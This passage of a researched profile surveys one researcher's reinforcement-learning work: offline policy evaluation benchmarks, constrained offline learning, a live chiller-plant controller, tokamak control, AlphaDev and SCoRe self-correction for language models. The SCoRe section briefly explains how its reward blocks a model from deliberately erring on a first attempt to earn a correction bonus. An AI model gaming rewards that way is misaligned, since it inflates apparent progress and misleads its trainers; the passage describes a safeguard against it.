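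FQE has its own hyperparameters, which the team left at their defaults. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, called this "a chicken-and-egg situation" and developed selection methods without hyperparameters. These methods worked on Atari games, but Zhang and Jiang had to combine them with off-policy evaluation for continuous actions. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) notes that most offline papers still reported results for the best settings, which avoids the selection problem.

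### Comparing the estimators

Paine and colleagues had tested only one evaluation method. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, compared several on common tasks. Paduraru was one of the 13 authors. The benchmark, known as DOPE, measures three things, which a small example can illustrate:

| Policy | True return | Estimate | True rank | Estimated rank |
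|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The absolute errors are 3, 1, 1 and 1, or 1.5 on average. Rank correlation depends only on the order. With $n$ policies, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of policy $i$, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15}=0.8$$

Regret is the return lost by trusting the estimates. Picking the policy with the highest estimate gives policy B, which has a true return of 8 instead of the 10 from policy A, so the regret is 2. Trying the top two policies finds A and reduces the regret to 0. Adding 100 to every estimate would make the errors much larger but wouldn't change the rank correlation or the regret, so an estimator can predict returns badly and still be good for choosing a policy.

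DOPE has two parts. The first uses nine control tasks from RL Unplugged, with policies trained offline on the same data that the estimators receive. The second uses D4RL, another collection of offline datasets, whose tasks include navigating mazes and using a robotic hand to open doors and hammer nails. Some of its data come from random actions or human demonstrations, and most of the policies to evaluate were trained separately, so their behavior can be very different from the behavior in the data.

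The estimators included two versions of FQE, two learned models of the environment, importance sampling, and a doubly robust method that combined importance sampling with FQE. Two others, DICE and the variational power method, estimate how much more often each state and action occurs under the target policy than in the data. The estimators' median results on the nine RL Unplugged tasks are below. Regret is for the best of the top five policies, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.

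| Estimator | Absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Autoregressive model | 9.71 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| FQE, distributional | 12.66 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| FQE, squared error | 27.91 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Standard model | 30.12 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Doubly robust | 24.63 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Variational power method | 46.22 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| DICE | 31.42 | −0.11 | 0.44 |
| Importance sampling | 44.29 | −0.17 | 0.54 |

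Normalised per-step importance sampling was the worst method at ranking policies, although it had done well in the 2012 study. In that study, the behaviour policy's probabilities were known. Fu and colleagues had to estimate them, and for policies that always take the same action in a given state, they had to add artificial noise to get probabilities at all. They suggested another reason, which was that the data came from agents at many stages of training, whereas in their experience all the methods work better when the behaviour policy is a noisy version of the target. On the running humanoid, however, importance sampling had a rank correlation of 0.91, among the best.

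No estimator ranked policies well on the D4RL tasks. The doubly robust method had the highest median correlation, at 0.26, followed by importance sampling at 0.23 and FQE at 0.21. The D4RL results include no learned models, so the autoregressive model's lead applies only to the more favourable data.

That model came from *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Zhang, Paine and colleagues, 2021), which Paduraru co-authored. A standard network predicts all the features of the next state at once and treats their errors as independent. An autoregressive network predicts them one at a time, like cascade sampling in Paduraru's master's thesis. The paper cites the thesis for an example where assuming independence fails. The autoregressive model predicted unseen data better than the standard one on all nine tasks. It needs a separate pass for every feature,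 but one trained model can evaluate any number of policies, whereas FQE trains a new network for each.

### Adding a few real trials

An engineer can often run a few candidate policies before choosing one. Paduraru also co-authored *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which studies how to use a small number of such trials. The method starts with an offline estimate for each policy, usually from FQE, and decides after every trial which policy to run next.

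It first combines the estimate and the trials for each policy, giving more weight to the less noisy source. With an offline estimate $\rho_k$ of variance $\sigma_\rho^2$, and $N_k$ trials with returns $r_k^i$ of variance $\sigma_r^2$, the combined value is

$$y_k=\frac{\rho_k/\sigma_\rho^2+\sum_i r_k^i/\sigma_r^2}{1/\sigma_\rho^2+N_k/\sigma_r^2}$$

Suppose the estimate is 60 with variance 100, and four trials, each with variance 400, average 40. Their average also has variance 100, so the combined value is 50, halfway between 60 and 40.

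A Gaussian process, a statistical model of how values vary together, then uses this information to predict how well similar policies will do. Two policies count as similar if they choose similar actions in the recorded states, which a computer can check without running either. If one policy does badly, the method also lowers its predictions for policies that behave like it. It next tries the policy whose predicted value plus an allowance for uncertainty is highest, so it also tests promising policies that have had few trials.

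On four tasks with a simulated robot arm and 200 candidate policies, the method cut the regret of the offline estimates by more than half in fewer than 100 trials. Splitting trials evenly among the policies without using the estimates did worse than relying on the estimates alone. Increasing the number of candidates from 25 to 200 made little difference to the method's performance, because the added policies behaved much like the original 25.

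The team also used a real robot arm that stacked objects. FQE already ranked the arm's policies very well, but fewer than 200 evaluations of five stacking attempts each reduced the regret further. The results varied a lot between repetitions. In a separate test, the team used the model to pick five of 69 saved versions of the best policy, and all five beat the version previously in use by about 1.6 to 5 per cent.

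Bad offline estimates can mislead the method. After 50 trials on the control tasks, starting with estimates from importance sampling or DICE could be worse than starting with none. The method also does nothing to keep the trials safe, and Konyushkova and colleagues assumed that a separate controller on the machine would stop a dangerous policy.

### COptiDICE: learning offline within a cost limit

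In constrained reinforcement learning, a policy must achieve a high return while keeping an expected cost below a limit. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) brought this problem to the offline setting. Jongmin Lee of KAIST, a South Korean university, did the work as an intern at DeepMind. Doina Precup, Paduraru's doctoral supervisor, was a co-author.

The usual approach trains a policy, a critic and a multiplier that penalises cost, all at once. Each depends on the others, and training can become unstable. COptiDICE instead looks for the best distribution $d(s,a)$, the share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps counting for less. If $d^D$ is the same distribution in the data, the problem is

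$$\max_{d\ge0}\ \mathbb{E}_d[R]-\alpha D_f(d\,\|\,d^D)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_d[C]\le\hat c$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $C$ the cost and $\hat c$ the limit. $D_f$ measures how far $d$ is from the data, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily to penalise that distance. A further condition ensures that some policy could actually produce $d$:

$$d(s')=\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a)+(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s')$$

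The left side is the time spent in state $s'$ across all actions, and the right side is the time that comes from starting there (with probability $p_0$) or arriving from other states.

Nobody can sample from $d$ without running the policy, so the method works with the ratio $w=d/d^D$, which says how much weight each recorded state and action should get. Unlike the weights for whole trajectories, this ratio does not multiply up over the steps of an episode. Adding the constraints to the objective with multipliers $\lambda$ for cost and $\nu(s)$ for the flow between states gives

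$$e(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda C(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s)$$

The quantity $e$ is how much better the action is than usual in that state, after the charge for its cost. The best $w$ then has a direct formula, such as $w=\max(0,\,1+e/\alpha)$ when the distance uses $f(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. An average action keeps its weight of 1, better ones gain weight, and sufficiently bad ones drop to zero. This leaves a single convex minimisation over $\lambda$ and $\nu$, at least before neural networks replace the exact quantities. In continuous problems, the final policy comes from imitating the recorded actions with these weights.

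### Why the cost needs an upper bound

The simplest way to estimate the cost is to average the recorded costs using the weights $w$. Lee and colleagues found that this often led to policies that exceeded the limit. An error in estimated reward may do no harm if the better actions still look better, but the cost has to stay below a specific limit.

Searching over many policies makes this worse. Suppose the limit is 0.10, a policy's true cost is 0.11, and the estimation error is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.02. The policy will appear to meet the limit about 31 per cent of the time. With ten such policies and independent errors, the chance that at least one appears to meet the limit is about 97.5 per cent.

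COptiDICE therefore constrains an upper bound on the cost. It looks for the reweighting $\tilde p$ of the data that makes the estimated cost as high as possible, while staying within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original data and respecting the flow between states:

$$\max_{\tilde p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[w\,C]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,d^D)\le\epsilon$$

Suppose a tenth of the recorded steps have cost 1, the rest have cost 0, and every $w$ is 1. The simple estimate is 0.10. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01 and the flow condition ignored, the reweighting can raise the share of costly steps to about 0.145. If the limit is 0.10, this exceeds it, so the policy would have to become more cautious.

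Lee and colleagues tested this on 10,000 randomly generated decision problems with a cost limit of 0.1 and between 10 and 2,000 recorded trajectories. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.09, a method that fitted a model to the data and optimised within it far exceeded the limit on small datasets. Staying close to the data helped, but only the upper bound kept costs reliably low. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.11, staying close to it meant copying its violations. Only COptiDICE generally met the limit, though it gave up some reward to do so when data were scarce.

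The experiments also used control tasks from the real-world suite, with data in which 80 per cent of the trajectories met the limit. Behaviour cloning was generally safe but earned little reward. CRR earned more but ignored the limit, and the version of COptiDICE without the upper bound often exceeded it. The full method was more reliable than either and earned much more than behaviour cloning. On a walking task, it also performed better than the others when most of the recorded trajectories broke the limit.

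COptiDICE's bound is not guaranteed to hold. An earlier method, CoinDICE, has a proof that its bound holds with a chosen confidence as the amount of data grows, if $\epsilon$ shrinks at the right rate. COptiDICE lets the user choose $\epsilon$ and reuses the weights it has already found to save computation. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the policy more cautious, but choosing it without running the policy is again a problem of offline hyperparameter selection.

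### Use in later research

Of these methods, COptiDICE has the clearest successor. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the same problem with the same family of methods and includes a full derivation of COptiDICE. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes beyond active policy selection by continuing to train the candidates during the trials. It forecasts how much each candidate will improve and uses the limited interaction on the most promising ones. Konyushkova and colleagues had suggested using the trials to improve the policies, but left this for later because it would add complexity.

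Researchers used DOPE to test new estimators. *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023), for example, tested its estimator on the D4RL part because it was harder. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) cites DOPE, and *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites RL Unplugged, though a citation is weaker evidence of use than a new experiment.

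By 2023, newer data had overtaken RL Unplugged, at least in scale. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) criticised RL Unplugged and similar collections as too small and artificial to capture the difficulties of real offline learning. Its own dataset has over a million games of StarCraft II, mostly between human amateurs.

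## Cooling plants, fusion, computer code and language models (2022–2026)

Most of Paduraru's earlier research at DeepMind used simulations. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) described live tests at two sites. Jerry Luo and Paduraru contributed equally to the project, which DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building-management systems.

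### How the cooling controller worked

A chiller plant cools the water that carries heat out of a large building. The chillers work like refrigerators and pass the heat to a second loop of water, and cooling towers release it outdoors. Rules written by engineers normally determine which machines run and their target values. The team's controller, BCOOLER, took over these decisions. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates, and chose 12 settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its reward was the negative of the energy used in those five minutes.

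BCOOLER's neural networks learned from the plant's records to predict the average power use over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each restricted measurement would reach, given the current measurements and a choice of settings. The training targets were the outcomes recorded after similar choices. The predictions therefore describe taking one action and then continuing as the recorded controller did, which avoids the off-policy corrections of Paduraru's earlier work. Picking the action with the best prediction improves on the recorded behaviour, and the team retrained the networks every day with the newest data. This cycle of estimating and improving is called policy iteration.

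The plant had 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the measurements. BCOOLER could always obey the limits on settings, because it generated only permitted combinations, up to 100,000 at a time. The limits on measurements depended on what the plant would do next. For these, BCOOLER used ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. It kept an action $a$ only if

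$$\mu_c(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_c(a)\le u$$

where $\mu_c$ is the networks' average prediction for the measurement, $\sigma_c$ is the spread of their predictions, $u$ is the limit, and $\alpha$ was 1. If the limit is 45°F and the networks predict 44.5°F with a spread of 0.8, the total is 45.3 and BCOOLER discards the action. The safety layer of 2018 corrected a single proposed action, whereas this method searches a large set.

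Among the remaining actions, BCOOLER usually chose the one with the lowest sum of predicted power use and spread. In 5 per cent of cases it explored, choosing at random but favouring actions for which the prediction minus the spread was low. Suppose action A is predicted to use 500 kW with a spread of 30, and action B 510 kW with a spread of 5. BCOOLER would normally choose B, because 515 is less than 530. When exploring, it would be more likely to choose A, because 470 is less than 505, and the result would show whether A was better.

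If no action passed the test, or if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, the old rules took over again. An operator then had to flip a switch before BCOOLER could resume.

### What made the plants difficult

There was less than a year of records from the old rules, and many settings hardly ever changed in that time. Networks trained on these records predicted well from the measurements while ignoring the settings, so a low prediction error did not show that they could compare actions. There was a similar problem in Paduraru's 2012 study, where the records had no examples of some actions.

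The team responded by testing the networks against facts about the equipment. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a cooling load of about 200 tons (700 kW of heat), but less at 800 tons. A few dozen relationships like this became the main test of whether a new network was fit to use. The team also cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50, and eventually trained only on data from BCOOLER. The old rules had produced about ten times as much data, but BCOOLER's was more varied.

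Writing down the limits was hard too. The building managers could recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to express every limit as a formula. Some combinations of limits ruled out every action, and the team had to work with Trane to relax them. Sensors also drifted out of calibration, and chillers became less efficient as they got dirty.

Chillers should not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so deciding how many to run requires looking more than 15 minutes ahead. The team used hand-written rules for this decision, so the energy savings come from learned and hand-written parts together. The tests were too short to measure what each part contributed.

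### The live tests

One site was a plant serving several university buildings, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the team alternated daily between BCOOLER and the existing rules for about three months to help make the comparison fair. It excluded the two hours after each switch, when the plant might still have been responding to the previous controller. It then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and averaged the differences, weighting each by how long the plant had spent in those conditions.

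BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use building. It kept measurements within their limits most of the time, about as often as the existing rules did. Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder, which gave the chillers colder water and saved more energy than the extra tower work used. BCOOLER also compensated for faulty sensors. When a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor that governed the limit, BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F to get water at the permitted 45°F.

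The savings grew during the test, perhaps because of more data, software fixes or cooler weather. They were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, when the machines run close to capacity and there are fewer choices about how to run them. Both tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, so a full summer might have shown smaller savings. But engineers had improved the existing rules while preparing for the tests, so a typical plant might have saved more.

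*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the result as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that it comes from two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The survey does not count the cooling of Google's data centres unless a public primary source shows that it used reinforcement learning and not just predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe the data-centre algorithm as similar to theirs. BCOOLER is close to predictive control because it looks only 15 minutes ahead, but it differs in that it explores and then updates its estimates from the results.

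dblp lists two related papers from 2022 with Paduraru as a co-author. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues presented a simulator of an industrial cooling system, which the live project had lacked. Wong, Dutta and colleagues applied hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides decisions between levels of control, to industrial heating and cooling.

### Fusion plasmas

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a hot, electrically charged gas, called a plasma, in a ring. In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues showed that a policy trained in simulation could control the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey, Michi and colleagues made the method more accurate and quicker to train. Their policy reads 92 measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coil circuits, 10,000 times a second. On a simple simulated task,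 a stricter reward cut the average error in the plasma's shape from 0.57 to 0.20 cm. For a longer task, the team started some copies of the simulator partway through, so the policy could train on later stages from the beginning. This cut the time needed to reach a reward of 96 out of 100 from 40 hours to about 10.

The gains in simulation carried over only partly to the real machine. On TCV, the policy with the stricter reward had a shape error of 0.86 cm, worse than the 0.70 cm of a policy with the ordinary reward, though both improved on an earlier controller's 1.21 cm. In a harder test, the error in positioning two key points of the magnetic field fell from 3.66 to 1.74 cm, but the plasma became unstable and the policy lost control after 0.58 seconds. Tracey and colleagues concluded that closing the gap between simulator and machine now mattered more than further progress in simulation.

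Researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to other tokamaks. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) covers shape and position control on DIII-D. Two 2026 papers concern EXL-50U: *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, which cites the 2023 work, and *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U*.

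### Sorting, memory and graphs

AlphaDev treated writing a fast program as a game. Each move added one low-level processor instruction, and the reward depended on whether the program gave correct results and how short or fast it was. A neural network guided the search through moves, as in DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reported a routine for sorting three numbers in 17 instructions, against 18 for the best human version, and one for sorting five numbers in 42 instead of 46. In one case, the program had to find the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C, but an earlier step had already put B and C in order, so it needed only to compare A with B. LLVM's standard C++ library, libc++, adopted routines based on these discoveries. The new routines were up to 70 per cent faster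 for sequences of five numbers, but only about 1.7 per cent faster for sequences of more than 250,000.

The team also tried a random search that repeatedly edits a program. It did worse than AlphaDev when it started from nothing. When it started from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on routines for a fixed number of items and needed less computing time. AlphaDev still did better on routines for varying numbers of items, where a shorter program is not always faster. Paduraru was one of the seven lead authors, according to the supplement by Mankowitz and colleagues.

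*Optimizing Memory Mapping Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a similar game to decide which data a machine-learning program should keep in a chip's fast memory. The system sped up 33 of 60 programs. The average gain across all 60 was 0.59 per cent for the system on its own and 4.05 per cent for a combined version. Paduraru was the last author of *Transformers Meet Directed Graphs* (2023), which adapted the type of network behind language models to graphs whose links have a direction.

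Daniel Mankowitz co-wrote the live cooling study and all the 2023 papers. dblp lists ten works by him and Paduraru from 2020 to 2023, which also include the study of real-world challenges, robust constrained learning and COptiDICE.

### Training a language model to correct itself

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model is the policy and the text it writes is the action. Aviral Kumar and Vincent Zhuang led the work on *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which aimed to get a model to improve its answer on a second attempt without being told whether the first was right. Paduraru contributed to the computing infrastructure.

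Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent when it was asked for a second attempt. It corrected wrong answers on 4.6 per cent of the problems but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8 per cent.

As a remedy, the team trained the model to imitate examples of successful corrections, using two versions of the data. One kept only the model's own successful corrections, and the other paired wrong answers with right ones. With the first version, accuracy fell by 14.2 points between the first and second attempts, a larger drop than before training. Adding examples in which both answers were right turned this into a gain of 0.4 points. The second version produced a gain of 1.8 points, but adding the same kind of examples taught that model never to change its answer.

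The team found two reasons. First, the examples contained the original model's mistakes, but the trained model made different ones. During training it got better at correcting the mistakes in the examples and worse at correcting its own. This kind of mismatch between recorded and new behaviour recurs in research on offline learning. Second, the models learned to give the best first answer they could and then barely change it.

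Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts deals with the first problem but not the second. On the training problems, getting the answer right at once and repeating it earns as much as correcting a mistake. The team's method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, and holds the first attempt close to the original model's:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[r_2-\beta_2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_1)\big)\Big]$$

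Here $r_2$ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 otherwise, $x_1$ is the problem, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' first answers differ, and $\beta_2$ sets the penalty for that difference. Because the first answers can hardly improve, the model has to increase its reward by changing them in its second answer.

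The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. The reward for the second attempt becomes

$$r_2+\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

where $r_1$ is the reward for the first attempt. With $\alpha=10$, the value used in the experiments, the four possible cases are:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for second attempt |
|---|---|---:|
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
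| Right | Wrong | −10 |

The training credits each attempt only with its own reward, so a deliberate mistake on the first attempt gains nothing from the later bonus, even though a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11 in total and two right answers earn only 2.

On the mathematics problems, the model trained with SCoRe scored 60.0 per cent on the first attempt and 64.4 per cent on the second, a gain of 4.4 points. Before this training, its accuracy had fallen by 11.2 points between attempts, so the change between attempts improved by 15.6 points. Most of that improvement, 14.4 points, came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and the other 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers.

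Training produced more real correction in code. The team trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. The gain from the second attempt rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points, and the share of problems that the model corrected rose from 7.9 to 15.2 per cent.

Both stages helped. Removing the first cut the gain on mathematics from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6. During training, the method needs problems whose answers a program can check. The team trained it for only one round of correction. Further rounds improved accuracy slightly before it levelled off.

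Later models made a separate second attempt less important. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes models trained with reinforcement learning to use extra computation before answering, whereas earlier Gemini models answered immediately. The newer models can do this in all subjects, and their accuracy increases the longer they take. Kumar and colleagues' model had already shown a small sign of this by occasionally correcting itself within a single attempt.

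### Present role

An undated page on which Paduraru describes himself as a DeepMind research scientist was online in January 2026. The latest dated evidence of his work there is from 2025, when the self-correction paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR and he was credited, without a specified role, among the many contributors to Gemini 2.5. He has made no known public statements on AI risk, alignment or governance.
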